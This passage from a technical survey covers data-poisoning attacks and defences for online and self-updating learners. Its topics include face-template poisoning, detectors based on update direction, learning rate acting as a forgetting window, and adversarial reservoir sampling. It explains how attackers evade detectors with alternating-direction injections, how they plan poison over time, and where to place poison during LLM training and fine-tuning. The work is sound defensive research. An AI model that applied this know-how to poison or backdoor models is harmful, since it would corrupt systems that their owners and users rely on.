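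Training only once on so little data is not necessarily safe either. In *Fishy Faces*, Garofalo, Rimmer and colleagues poisoned a face-authentication system by adding a single crafted image to its SVM's training data. This attack requires access to the training data, whereas self-update lets an attacker begin after the owner has enrolled and the device has stored the template securely.

### Detecting a template that is being moved

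Kloft and Laskov's limit on false alarms would do little against the glasses attack, because the attack barely increases rejections of the real user. A phone also has no separate set of verified images for measuring those rejections. Later defences are based on how the template moves.

*Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (Russu, 2017) describes a system that compares the current average with the average k updates earlier, and restores the earlier one if the two are more than a set distance d apart. An attacker who moves the average at full speed shifts it by k·r/n in k updates, so d has to be smaller than that to catch him. In Russu's example, which used five enrolment samples, the attack would have taken nine fakes, and the system detected it after four.

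Russu acknowledges that smaller steps would evade the check but would require many more fakes. The point of comparison also moves with the template, so the check limits how fast an attacker can shift the template but not how far. It could also block legitimate updates. Lovisotto and colleagues point out that images of a user with a beard may form a separate group some distance from the user's other images, and that a fixed limit on movement could prevent the system from learning that group.

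They propose checking the direction of updates instead. Poisoned samples should all lie on the attacker's side of the template, while genuine ones should scatter around it. For each new sample x_i, the system calculates the difference Δ_i = c − x_i from the current average c, and then the cosine of the angle between consecutive differences:

cos φ = (Δ_i · Δ_(i+1)) / (‖Δ_i‖ ‖Δ_(i+1)‖)

A cosine near 1 means that both samples lie in almost the same direction. If it exceeds a threshold, the system treats the samples as poison and removes them.

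Lovisotto and colleagues tested this detector on more than 1.1 million genuine updates. They grouped each user's images by age, pose, facial hair or glasses, because a sequence of similar images could look like an attack. With FaceNet and ResNet-50, the equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where the detector flags genuine updates as often as it misses poisoned ones) was between 6% and 8% for age, pose and facial hair and just over 14% for glasses. Error rates were somewhat lower with VGG16. Sunglasses were especially difficult for the detector because they moved everyone's images in a consistent direction. The detector detected more than 99% of attacks on the centroid classifier at the second injection, when the system still accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's undisguised images.

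An error rate of about 8% may be too high for everyday use, since someone who unlocks their phone 50 times a day would trigger about four false alarms. If the phone only discards the flagged samples, the owner may not notice, but the template might never adapt to someone who has just started wearing glasses. The test also put each user's images in random order, whereas consecutive logins on a real phone share a camera and often the same room and lighting, so real sequences may look more suspicious than those in the test.

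The detector still worked on ageing faces in this test, with an equal error rate of 4.5% to 7.1%, depending on the network. However, each ageing sequence contained images from within a three-year span in random order, so it did not show a face growing gradually older. Ageing is so slow that differences in pose and lighting probably hide its direction between logins. A check that compared averages over several months would be more likely to confuse ageing with a slow attack.

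Lovisotto and colleagues did not test an attacker who varies his direction. In the centroid model, he could do so cheaply. Suppose he can place samples anywhere on the edge of the accepted region, and aims alternately at an angle β to either side of his own face. The sideways movements cancel, while each sample still makes a fraction cos β of the usual progress. Consecutive samples are an angle of 2β apart, so to bring their cosine down to a threshold τ he needs cos 2β = τ. His progress per sample is then

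cos β = √((1 + τ)/2)

For τ = 0.5, the attacker keeps 87% of his speed. He would keep 71% even if the system flagged every pair of updates less than 90 degrees apart. An attacker who can only change the colours of his glasses would find it much harder to aim this accurately, so the detector may still work well against him. Adding up the updates over a longer period would reveal the zigzag, but would also pick up more genuine changes.

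The attacker could also wait for the owner to log in between injections, so that two poisoned samples never arrive in a row. This limits an attack on a centroid, because one injection for every 50 genuine logins could move the average by only about 0.02 radii. Waiting only delays an attack on the maximum classifier, and the attacker may not even need a second injection. With equal weights, 38% to 61% of attacks on that classifier succeeded after the first attempt, before there were two poisoned samples to compare.

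A system can also ask for proof of identity that does not depend on the template. According to Lovisotto and colleagues, Windows Hello requires a PIN or password before it updates a template. To poison the template, an attacker would therefore need a PIN or password that already lets them log in. However, the owner has to type the PIN or password for every update, and avoiding that was one reason to use face recognition.

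## Online classifiers that store no data and forget through their learning rate

A filter that uses average-out stores only its current average. Many classifiers that learn from a stream similarly adjust their parameters slightly after each example and then discard the example. An attacker therefore has no stored point to evict, but old examples still lose influence at a pace that depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment.

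### The learning rate as a window

Gradient descent moves a model's parameters a short way in the direction that reduces its error fastest. Suppose the model is a single point c, and its error on an example x is half the squared distance between them, ½‖x − c‖². The best direction is then x − c, and one step with learning rate η gives

c' = c + η(x − c)

With η = 1/n, this is exactly the average-out update. Each later step multiplies the existing contents of c by 1 − 1/n, so an example that arrived k steps ago has weight

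(1/n)(1 − 1/n)^k

A constant learning rate therefore acts as a soft window. At η = 0.001, the latest 1,000 examples carry 63% of the weight and the 1,000 before them carry 23%. When the learning rate changes over time, the weight of the i-th example after t steps is

η_i (1 − η_(i+1)) (1 − η_(i+2)) … (1 − η_t)

If the learning rate falls as 1/t, all these weights are equal, which gives the keep-everything learner.

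*Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to large language models. The usual training method, AdamW, multiplies every parameter by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. The parameters are therefore a weighted average of past updates over a window of roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, or 10,000 steps with the typical λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.001. This description is approximate because each update also depends on the current parameters, so an early poisoned example can influence later updates too.

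### Where in the stream poison works best

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied when an attacker should act against such a classifier. Their learner separates two classes with a linear boundary and updates it by gradient descent after each example. The attacker knows the whole stream and its order in advance and, unlike an injection attacker, can alter up to K of its examples. The learner forces every feature into the range from −1 to 1, so the attacker can't use extreme values.

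The attacker's best timing depends on which models he wants to damage. In Wang and Chaudhuri's semi-online setting, only the final model matters, as when a company trains on a stream and then deploys the result. In the fully online setting, the system makes predictions while it learns, as a tool that forecasts share prices might, so the attacker tries to maximise the total error of all the intermediate models.

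To calculate the effect of altering one example, the attacker has to follow the change through every later update. He can do this efficiently with the chain rule, but he can't try every choice of K positions to alter. Wang and Chaudhuri therefore tested three search methods. The Incremental attack repeatedly alters whichever example currently has the most effect. The Interval attack looks for the best block of K consecutive examples. Teach-and-Reinforce alters some examples at the start of the stream and spaces the other alterations evenly over the rest of it.

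They ran these attacks on streams of 400 examples from four datasets: artificial two-dimensional points, handwritten digits (1 against 7), pictures of sandals and boots, and spam. The learner started from a model trained on clean data and used a learning rate that was constant, decayed slowly (proportional to 1/√t) or decayed fast (proportional to 1/t). The table compares the stream positions that the Incremental and Interval attacks chose in the semi-online setting with the weights that the same learning rates would give in a simple average. The weights were calculated for this report, using the paper's settings for the digits.

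| Learning rate | Weight of the first 40 examples | Weight of the last 40 examples | Where the attacks acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.005 | 3% | 18% | end |
| Slow decay, 0.1/√t | 4% | 19% | end |
| Fast decay, 0.25/t | 38% | 3% | start |
| Keep-everything, 1/t | 10% | 10% | not tested |

A classifier forgets at a somewhat different pace from an average, but the weights match the chosen positions. The weights also show that a decreasing learning rate doesn't always act like keeping every example. At 0.25/t, each new example gets less than an equal share of the weight, so the earliest examples in the stream count most.

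In the fully online setting, the attacks mostly fell at the start of the stream whatever the learning rate, because an early change can damage every later model. Teach-and-Reinforce was the most effective overall in this setting, while the other two did best when only the final model mattered. The best of the three outperformed simple label flipping and an attack that ignored the order of the data. The attacks were much less effective on the artificial data.

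All three attacks did more damage under fast decay than under the other learning rates. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest that the learner then depends too heavily on a few early examples. They recommend methods that spread this dependence, such as averaging all the models from the second half of the steps so far, but they did not test this. In the simple average above, averaging the models would help at a constant learning rate, cutting the weight of the last 40 examples from 18% to 2% and leaving no block of 40 with more than about 12%. Under fast decay, it would increase the weight of the first 40 from 38% to 41%, because all the averaged models depend on the same early examples.

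### Order in one-shot training

In one-shot training, an attacker can't gain from timing if the learner finds the best fit to the whole dataset and only one best fit exists. An average, for example, is the same in any order, and 40 poisoned examples out of 400 always carry 10% of its weight.

Neural networks don't fully meet this condition, because they usually train by gradient descent on one small batch after another. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) reports that a network had lower accuracy over five passes through 60,000 examples when a short, adversarially chosen sequence came first, although the examples and labels were unchanged. The network still learned, and finished with higher accuracy than after its first pass. An attacker who controls the order of the examples can therefore still do some harm, even if the dataset is fixed and has been inspected.

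Later examples don't always affect the final model most. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) measured how well fully trained language models predicted each batch of their own training data. The models did best on batches from some way before the end, because the learning rate had fallen so low by the final steps that the last batches hardly changed them. In one test, the researchers inserted the same 5 billion tokens of code-heavy text at ten different positions in a run of 50 billion. The model learned the most about code when the text came where the measurements predicted. The study doesn't involve attacks, but it suggests that an attacker who cares only about the final model should often place poison late in training, before the learning rate gets close to zero.

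*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested the timing of poison during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model. Poison spread evenly through the data worked best, and poison at the end also worked if there were at least 100 poisoned samples. Training on clean data afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero, as expected for a soft window. The evidence on early poison is unclear because, according to the text, 20 samples were enough at the beginning but not at the end, while according to a figure caption, early poison was mostly ineffective.

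### Poisoning as a control problem

Real attackers rarely know what data will arrive next. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) drops the assumption that they do and treats poisoning as a control problem. The state consists of the current model and the genuine example that has just arrived. The attacker's action is to replace that example with an altered one before it reaches the learner. The attacker knows the learner's update rule and sees the model after every step, but doesn't know future examples or the distribution they come from.

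Each step has a running cost:

cost = λ × (how far the model is from the attacker's goal) + (how much he altered the example)

Here λ is a weight that the attacker chooses, unrelated to weight decay. He wants to minimise the sum of all future costs, with a cost t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The experiments used γ = 0.99, so a cost 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

A small example shows why the attacker should plan ahead. Suppose the learner keeps a running average c with η = ½, so each update gives c' = (c + a)/2, where a is the altered example. The average and all genuine examples start at 0. An exploit gets through whenever the average is at least 3. The attacker incurs a penalty of 5 for each step on which the exploit remains blocked after the update, and a penalty of a for changing an example from 0 to a.

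A greedy attacker looks only at the current step. He would have to send a 6 to raise the average to 3, which is worse for him than the penalty of 5, so he does nothing. The same calculation applies at every later step. A planner sends the 6 once and then holds the average at 3 by sending a 3 each time.

| Step | Greedy: example, new average | Greedy: cost | Planned: example, new average | Planned: cost |
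|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 5 | 6, 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 5 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 5 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 15 | | 12 |

The planner is already ahead after two steps, with a total of 9 against 10. The greedy attack on average-out was optimal in Kloft and Laskov's analysis, but there every accepted request adds the same amount to the attacker's total.

The attacker has to predict future examples to make such a plan. In model predictive control, he uses the examples he has seen so far to sample a plausible future of h steps and calculates the best sequence of alterations for it. He carries out only the first alteration, observes what happens and plans again. Zhang and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning, in which one neural network generates alterations and another estimates their long-term cost. This method doesn't need a formula for the learner's update. In the real-data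 tests, the networks were trained on 1,000 earlier examples before the attack.

In a synthetic test, the learner tracked the centres of two groups of points at −1 and +1, and the attacker wanted to push its estimates to −3 and +3. The total costs over 500 steps were:

| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Greedy | 3,372 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,267 |
| Model predictive control | 1,265 |
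| Full knowledge of the future | 1,256 |

The learning rate was 0.01, so altering an example by one unit moved the model by at most 0.01 at the next step. The greedy attacker therefore had little reason to accept the penalty for large alterations, although their effect would have lasted for around 100 steps. The planning attackers made large alterations at first and then needed only small ones to hold the model in place.

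Tests on ten combinations of real datasets and learners gave the same pattern. In seven of them, predictive control looked 80 steps ahead and matched the attacker who knew the future. In the other three, it looked only 20 steps ahead to save computing time, and reinforcement learning did better.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on the extra cost of not knowing the data distribution. If the attacker's estimate of the distribution differs from the true one by at most ε, summed over all possible examples, and no single step costs more than C_max, then

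extra cost ≤ γ·C_max·ε/(1 − γ)²

The comparison is with an attacker who knows the distribution but still can't predict individual examples. For γ = 0.99, the right-hand side of the bound is 9,900·C_max·ε. The total discounted cost can't exceed 100·C_max, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.01. For a dataset of 1,000 different examples, the paper's formula would require almost 14 million observations to guarantee such a small ε with 95% confidence. The experiments are much better evidence that a realistic attacker loses little.

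### The long-run effect of a steady attack

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, calculated where a learner ends up if an attack continues indefinitely. They use a teacher–student model, a common simplification in the theory of learning. A fixed function, the teacher, supplies correct labels, and a student of the same form learns from them by gradient descent. The attacker leaves the inputs alone and moves each label part of the way towards the one he wants:

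altered label = (1 − a) × correct label + a × attacker's label

For a linear student that learns from very large batches, the result is easy to derive. If the attacker keeps a constant, the student settles at a fraction a of the way from the teacher to his target. The remaining distance costs him an amount proportional to (1 − a)², and the alteration costs C·a², where a small C means that he can attack cheaply. The total is lowest at

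a = 1/(1 + C)

The student therefore moves smoothly towards the target as C falls, but its accuracy changes abruptly. Suppose the attacker wants every yes-or-no answer reversed. The student's output is then 1 − 2a times the correct output. At a = 0.49 the output is only 2% of its correct size but still has the right sign, so every answer is correct. By a = 0.51 the sign has flipped and every answer is wrong. Accuracy drops from 100% to zero at C = 1, so an operator who monitors only accuracy would get no warning.

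If the attacker can alter only a fraction ρ of each batch, the student settles at 1/(1 + C/ρ), as if the penalty on each alteration were 1/ρ times as large. This formula assumes he can supply labels more extreme than his target. If he can't, and alters all the labels he controls by the same proportion a, the student can move no further than ρ. He would then need to control more than half of the labels to reverse its answers. The limit is the same for a centroid with a fixed acceptance test.

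Small batches help a greedy attacker who uses the same a for every label in a batch. With P examples per batch, his attack brings the student to an average position of

1/(1 + C·P/(P + 2))

For C = 1, this is 0.75 with single examples, 0.55 with batches of ten and 0.5 with very large batches. In small batches he can adapt a to the particular examples. If he can choose a separately for each example, he reaches 0.75 with any batch size.

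Margiotta and colleagues also found that a greedy attack can come close to one with full knowledge of the future. Zhang and colleagues' greedy attacker did badly because it undervalued lasting effects, and a single well-chosen weight can largely correct this. Margiotta and colleagues' attacker gives extra weight to the model's state after the next update, to account for all the later steps on which the alteration will still have an effect. It tunes this weight in advance using simulations. In their linear model, the theory suggests a weight of 50 for the settings they used. In the three-step example above, a greedy attacker who counted the penalty as 10 instead of 5 would send the 6 and then follow the planner's course exactly.

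The tests on real data used handwritten digits (1 against 7) and photographs of cats and dogs. For the digits, the researchers attacked a logistic regression and a small neural network, LeNet, training all their parameters. For the photographs, they attacked two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, pretrained on another image collection, training only the final layer. Accuracy collapsed beyond a critical attack strength in all four models, and smaller batches made the attacks more effective. In the two larger networks, weight decay kept the student from fully reaching either the teacher or the attacker's target.

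The learner had no defence, and the attacker could calibrate his method during a clean training phase. The data came from an unchanging distribution, so the study doesn't show how well the attack would work when genuine data also drift, which is the main reason for a learner to forget.

### Guarantees against online attackers

These experiments show that particular attacks work, but a defender also wants to know the worst that any attack could do. Bose and colleagues calculate such limits, called certificates, for attackers who watch the model and adapt. They choose a function V that gives every possible model a score, and then find the largest possible value of

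current damage + expected V after the next update − current V

over all models and all allowed attacks. Over a long run, each score is added at one step and subtracted at the next, so the scores cancel and only the damage remains. Its long-run average can't exceed that largest value.

One of their learners estimates an average with the same update as average-out. The attacker must keep his points within a fixed distance R of the true average, so if he supplies a share ν of the points, he can shift the expected estimate by at most νR. The same limit holds under any fixed acceptance test. The certificate also covers random variation around the expected estimate, and this variation grows with the learning rate.

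One defence adds specially shaped random noise to each update, and its reported error is much lower than without the noise. This improvement is hard to explain if the attacker always pushes in one direction, because the update is linear and independent noise can only increase the expected squared error. Any benefit must come from disrupting attackers who react to the model's current state.

For linear classifiers, Bose and colleagues' method chooses the learning rate and the regularisation strength, which shrinks old parameters much as weight decay does. Their tests included image classification with 1–5% poisoned data and a model that learns how helpful people find a chatbot's answers. None of the attacks they tried on the image classifiers did more damage than the certified bound. Poorly chosen settings made the learner much more vulnerable. They leave deep networks to future work.

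Some recent defences have been tested against much weaker attackers. *Online AutoML* (2026) evaluates adversarial training, which includes attacked examples in the training data, for several streaming classifiers on networks of connected devices. At the highest poisoning rate, the best defended classifiers reached F1 scores (which combine missed detections and false alarms) of 0.904 against flipped labels and 0.933 against added noise. Since Wang and Chaudhuri found label flipping weaker than attacks that exploit the learner's updates, these scores are weak evidence of how well the defences would work against an attacker who plans his timing.

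Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, ask when a defence can guarantee that the model still converges to the right answer. Their learner receives a series of tasks, each with its own dataset, and can't return to earlier data. It fits each new task while paying a penalty for moving away from the previous model. In the simplest case, with squared distance as the error and a penalty of strength h, the new model is

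(average of the new task + h × previous model)/(1 + h)

This is average-out with n = 1 + h, so a stronger penalty acts as a longer window. For learners of this type, Hu and Duan reach the following results:

| Tasks the attacker poisons | Kind of poison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A constant fraction | Shifts the data in a consistent direction | No general guarantee |
| A constant fraction | Random noise with no strength limit | No general guarantee |
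| A constant fraction | Random noise of limited strength | Convergence |
| A fixed number, however long the series | Any | Convergence with their detection method |

Limited random noise averages out as the learner sees more tasks, but, as with the centroid detector, a consistent shift from a constant share of the data never does.

When only a few tasks are attacked, the defence rejects unusually large updates. But a large update may come from either a poisoned task or a clean task correcting a model that earlier poison has already moved. Hu and Duan combine the last two updates to cancel the influence of everything before them, so the learner can judge the two latest tasks even if the model was already poisoned.

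*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) considers learners that store no past examples and an attacker who can access only one task in the series and can't see the model. Many standard defences assume that only a small part of the training data is poisoned, but here the attacker may control all the data the learner currently has. In Hu and Duan's terms this is a limited attack that a defence can contain, but their analysis assumes that all clean tasks come from the same distribution. When tasks differ, a genuine new task can also cause a large update, and rejecting that update would stop the learner from learning the task.

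## Random samples of a stream against an attacker who sees the sample

The learners described so far forget because they give recent data more weight, through a short window or a constant learning rate. Reservoir sampling keeps a fixed number of examples without favouring recent ones, and some neural networks use it to choose which past examples to rehearse. It stores the first k items of a stream, then admits the t-th item with probability k/t, replacing a random stored item. Random-out also discards at random, but it admits every item that passes the acceptance test.

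The falling admission probability gives every item the same chance, k/T, of being in the reservoir after T arrivals. Item t enters with probability k/t. At a later arrival s, it leaves only if the new item enters and happens to replace it, which has probability (k/s)·(1/k) = 1/s. Its chance of surviving every arrival from t + 1 to T is therefore

t/(t+1) × (t+1)/(t+2) × … × (T−1)/T = t/T

and k/t multiplied by t/T is k/T. Early items are more likely to enter but face more later arrivals, and the two effects cancel.

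Each item has the same chance of being in the sample even if an attacker is watching it. But the sample as a whole may not resemble the stream, because the attacker can choose each new item based on which earlier ones were sampled.

### The sampling game

Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, model this as a game between a sampler and an attacker. In each round the attacker submits an item, the sampler updates its sample at random, and the attacker sees the updated sample before choosing the next item. He knows the algorithm and has unlimited computing power, but he can't predict the sampler's future random choices. He supplies the whole stream, and no acceptance test screens his items.

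An attacker rarely sees a sample directly but may be able to infer parts of it. One example is a network device that routes traffic according to statistics from a sample of packets. An attacker who watches the routing learns something about the sample and can adjust his traffic.

The attacker tries to make the sample misrepresent the stream, and poisoned items count as part of the stream just as genuine ones do. If 30% of the stream is poison, a perfectly representative sample is also 30% poison. A guarantee therefore limits only what the attacker can gain from the sampling, not what he gains by supplying part of the data.

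Ben-Eliezer and Yogev define "representative" using a family of sets fixed in advance, such as "all requests of at most b bytes" for every length b. The sample is an ε-approximation of the stream if, for every set in the family, the share of the sample that falls in the set differs from the share of the stream that does by at most ε.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 requests are at most 480 bytes long, and that a sample of 50 contains 18 of them. The shares are 30% and 36%, so the sample meets a limit of ε = 0.1 at this length. It must also meet the limit at every other length. If it does, the sample's median lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the stream. If all the lengths also lie within a span of 100 bytes, the sample's average differs from the stream's by at most 10 bytes.

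### An attack that makes the stored items the smallest

Their attack is easiest to follow against Bernoulli sampling, which stores each item independently with probability p and never discards one. The items are numbers between 0 and 1. The attacker keeps track of a range, initially the whole interval, and always sends its midpoint. If the sampler stores the number, he continues in the upper half of the range, and otherwise in the lower half. A possible start looks like this:

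| Number sent | Sampler's choice | Next range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | not stored | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | stored | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | not stored | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | not stored | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 0.28125 | stored | 0.28125 to 0.3125 |
| 0.296875 | not stored | 0.28125 to 0.296875 |

The sample now contains 0.25 and 0.28125, the two smallest of the six numbers. The attacker chooses every new number to be larger than all the stored ones and smaller than all the others, so the sample consists of exactly the smallest numbers in the stream, however long the attack continues. He has no influence over which numbers the sampler stores, but he waits for each random choice and then places all later numbers on the side that makes the choice look biased.

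The same strategy works against a reservoir, except that the final sample may not be exactly the k smallest items, because a reservoir later discards some of the items it has admitted. The sample still comes entirely from the admitted items, which are the smallest in the stream. The reservoir admits about k(1 + ln(T/k)) items in expectation. With k = 1,000 and T = 100,000, that is about 5,600, so the whole sample comes from roughly the lowest 5.6% of the stream.

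Each step of the attack halves the range, so a stream of 100,000 items would require numbers with about 100,000 binary digits. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev call the attack "theoretical only" because storing even one such number would take memory proportional to the length of the stream.

They also give a version that uses up the range more slowly when p is small. Because the sampler then rejects most items, the attacker sends a number near the top of the range instead of the midpoint. A rejection removes only a fraction p of the range, while the rarer acceptance removes all but a fraction p. With p = 0.01 and 10,000 possible values, two acceptances leave the attacker almost no values to choose from. This limit protects a filter that looks only at request lengths.

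The economical attack is physically possible with more complicated data, such as long text strings in alphabetical order. For p = 0.01 and 100,000 items, a new calculation for this report gives a requirement of about 8,100 binary digits per item, or roughly 1,000 bytes. A reservoir of 1,000 would require about 21,000 digits, because it admits more items along the way. Long strings can supply that many digits, but the attack would matter only to a learner whose behaviour depends on such a fine ordering.

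### How large a sample is safe

For a stream fixed in advance, the necessary sample size depends on the family's VC dimension. This is the largest number of points from which the sets in the family can pick out every possible subset. For the family "at most b bytes" it is 1. A set can include or exclude any single length, but with lengths of 470 and 500 bytes no set of this kind contains 500 without 470. In general, a sample of size

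k ≥ C·(d + ln(1/δ))/ε²

is an ε-approximation with probability at least 1 − δ, where d is the VC dimension and C is a constant. This covers one-shot training on a random sample of a fixed dataset, since the attacker has to place all his points before the sampling starts.

The attack shows that this size is not always enough against an adaptive attacker, since it defeats small samples even though the VC dimension is 1. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that a reservoir is safe against every adaptive attacker if

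k ≥ 2·(ln M + ln(2/δ))/ε²

where M is the number of sets in the family. The length of the stream doesn't appear. With lengths from 1 to 10,000 bytes, M is 10,000. For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives k ≥ 2,580. For 64-bit numbers, which have about 18 billion billion possible values, it gives 9,610. With numbers of 8,100 binary digits, it gives more than 1.1 million, which exceeds the length of the 100,000-item stream and so guarantees nothing useful.

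The dependence on ln M is largely unavoidable. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev show that, for families like this one, the attack succeeds when the reservoir is smaller than a constant times ln M/ln T. They don't establish whether an attack exists for sample sizes between that bound and the safe size.

The number of sets can also grow quickly with the number of features. Suppose a filter measures 250 features, each with 256 possible values, and the sample must be representative for every box-shaped region. Then ln M is about 2,600 and the formula requires more than 520,000 stored items. A learner that needs only a few summary statistics can use a much smaller family of sets.

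### Why watching the sample doesn't help with a single set

The proof begins with one fixed set R. At arrival i, the sampler can estimate how many items of the stream have fallen in R by scaling up the number in its reservoir:

estimated count = (i/k) × (number of stored items in R)

Let Z be this estimate minus the true count. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev show that the expected change in Z is zero at every step, whatever the attacker sends. A sequence with this property, such as a gambler's total winnings in a fair game, is called a martingale.

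Suppose a reservoir holds ten items after 99 arrivals, and three of them are in R. The estimated count is 9.9 × 3 = 29.7. If the attacker now sends an item in R, the true count rises by 1. The reservoir admits the item with probability 0.1, and an admitted item replaces one outside R with probability 0.7. The reservoir therefore holds four items in R with probability 0.07, and the estimate becomes 40. Otherwise it still holds three, and the estimate becomes 30. The expected estimate is 0.07 × 40 + 0.93 × 30 = 30.7, exactly one more than before. If the attacker instead sends an item outside R, the true count stays the same, and so does the expected estimate, at 0.03 × 20 + 0.97 × 30 = 29.7.

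The attacker can therefore choose what to bet on in each round, but he can't find a bet that favours him. What remains is chance, and the proof has to show that luck rarely carries Z far from zero. One stored item stands for i/k items of the stream, so a single change can move the estimate by about i/k. The best-known inequality for martingales uses only the largest possible jump, and here it would require a sample that grows with the length of the stream. Large jumps are rare, however, because admission has probability k/i. An inequality that also uses the variance of each step gives

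P(the two shares differ by at least ε) ≤ 2·e^(−ε²k/2)

For M sets, the chance that at least one goes wrong is at most M times the chance for a single set. Requiring this bound to be at most δ and solving for k gives the formula above.

This argument also explains the difference between M and the VC dimension. If the stream is fixed, many sets in the family contain exactly the same stream items, so they need no separate check. For example, a cutoff can divide a stream of T lengths in at most T + 1 ways, however many values are possible. More refined arguments remove the dependence on T. An adaptive attacker hasn't yet chosen his later items, so any cutoff could turn out to matter.

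If the defender cares about only one set, M is 1 and a reservoir of 738 items is enough for ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence. That set can be the items the attacker injected, even though the defender doesn't know which items those are. Watching the reservoir therefore doesn't help the attacker much if he only wants more of his own points in it. It helps him when he can choose among many possible distortions as the stream develops.

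A learner that predicts continuously needs a representative sample at every moment, not only at the end. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev check the sample at a series of points, each at most 1 + ε/4 times as far along the stream as the last. Neither the stream nor the reservoir is likely to change much between checks. With ε = 0.1, k = 1,000 and T = 100,000, about 190 checks cover the whole stream. The required sample size gains a term that grows only as ln(ln T), along with a larger constant. Bernoulli sampling can't guarantee a representative sample at every moment, because it may fail to store the first item.

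### Counting mistakes instead of sets

Families with the same number of sets can differ greatly in how much they help an attacker. Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in their survey *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, credit Alon and colleagues (2021) with identifying the Littlestone dimension, a measure from the theory of online learning, as the quantity that matters.

The Littlestone dimension comes from a guessing game. An opponent has a set from the family in mind and presents points one at a time. The learner guesses whether each point belongs to the set and then hears the answer. The opponent may change his mind about the set as long as some set in the family fits all his answers so far. The dimension is the number of mistakes he can force the best learner to make.

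For the family "at most b bytes" with 10,000 lengths, the opponent can force 13 mistakes. He presents the middle of the remaining range and declares the learner wrong whatever it guesses, which halves the number of possible cutoffs. The sampling attack halves the range in the same way, with the sampler's random choices in place of the learner's guesses. If the items can be any real numbers between 0 and 1, the opponent can continue forever, so the dimension is infinite and no fixed sample size is safe against an attacker with an unlimited stream.

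For this family the new measure hardly improves on ln M, because both grow with the logarithm of the number of values. The improvement is much larger for the family in which each set contains a single value. A learner that guesses "no" until it is wrong makes only one mistake, which reveals the set, so the Littlestone dimension is 1 however many values exist. A sample whose size doesn't depend on the number of values is therefore enough to estimate any one item's share of the stream, so an attacker who watches the sample can't make one repeated request look much more common than it is.

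### Sampling by importance and from recent data

Uniform sampling can miss rare but important items, such as a small cluster far from the rest of the data. Braverman, Hassidim and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness of Streaming Algorithms through Importance Sampling*, studied samplers that store unusual items with a higher probability. The attacker can influence these probabilities because they depend on the items already sent. But the sampler uses fresh randomness for each new item, which is enough to keep several common methods reliable.

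They contrast these methods with linear sketches, which compress the data with a random matrix chosen at the start and used throughout. An attacker who learns enough about the matrix can send inputs that it maps to zero, and the sketch then misses them completely. A sampler instead makes new random choices after the attacker has committed to an item.

Another of their methods, merge and reduce, compresses each block of data into a coreset, a small weighted subset that gives nearly the same total error as the full block for every model under consideration. It then combines pairs of coresets, compresses each result, discards the originals, and repeats this at higher levels. Woodruff and Zhou point out that the method builds each coreset only after all of its data have arrived, using new randomness. Errors add up across levels, so each compression has to be more accurate than the final result.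 A stream of about a million items needs 20 levels, and for a final error of 10%, each level can add only about 0.25%.

Importance sampling requires care when unusual items may be poison. A sampler that stores ordinary items with probability 0.01 and a distant item with probability 1 corrects for the difference by giving each stored ordinary item a weight of 100 and the distant item a weight of 1. A learner that trains on the stored items without these weights would count the distant item 100 times too heavily relative to the ordinary ones, and an attacker could exploit this by injecting unusual data.

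These results mostly concern the whole stream so far, but a learner that must adapt to change needs a sample of recent data. Braverman and colleagues mention that merge and reduce also has applications to sliding windows, but their robustness theorem covers the growing stream. *Tight Bounds for Adversarially Robust Streams and Sliding Windows via Difference Estimators* (2020) covers both settings, but for numerical summaries such as the norm of a vector.

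For uniform sampling, the Bernoulli result extends to a sliding window by a short argument, which is new to this report. Let the sampler store each arrival with probability p and delete it after W further arrivals. The random choices for the latest W items are independent of everything that happened earlier. Those items therefore form a sampling game of their own, in which the attacker merely starts with some extra knowledge, and Ben-Eliezer and Yogev's guarantee already covers attackers with any strategy. Their formula requires an expected sample size of

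pW ≥ 10·(ln M + ln(4/δ))/ε²

which is about 13,600 for 10,000 possible lengths, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence at any one moment. The size varies by chance, and the constant is larger than for a reservoir, but the result shows that a sample can expire old data and still resist an attacker who sees it.

### A reservoir in the centroid detector

Reservoir sampling makes it possible to separate two properties that a sliding window combines, namely limited storage and a preference for recent data. The following calculation, also new to this report, applies it to the centroid detector from the earlier sections. The detector now trains on the average c of a reservoir of k accepted requests. When the t-th accepted request x arrives, the reservoir admits it with probability k/t. If admitted, it replaces a stored request that lies, on average, at c, and so moves the average by (x − c)/k in expectation.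 The expected movement per request is

(k/t) × (x − c)/k = (x − c)/t

The k cancels, leaving exactly the distance that the average of a keep-everything learner moves when it receives its t-th point. The expected displacement therefore follows the same logarithmic curve. If the attack begins when the reservoir has just filled with its first 1,000 requests, an attacker who supplies every later request needs about 19,000 of them to move the average three radii. A direct calculation of the variance gives a typical deviation of about 0.07 radii from that distance.

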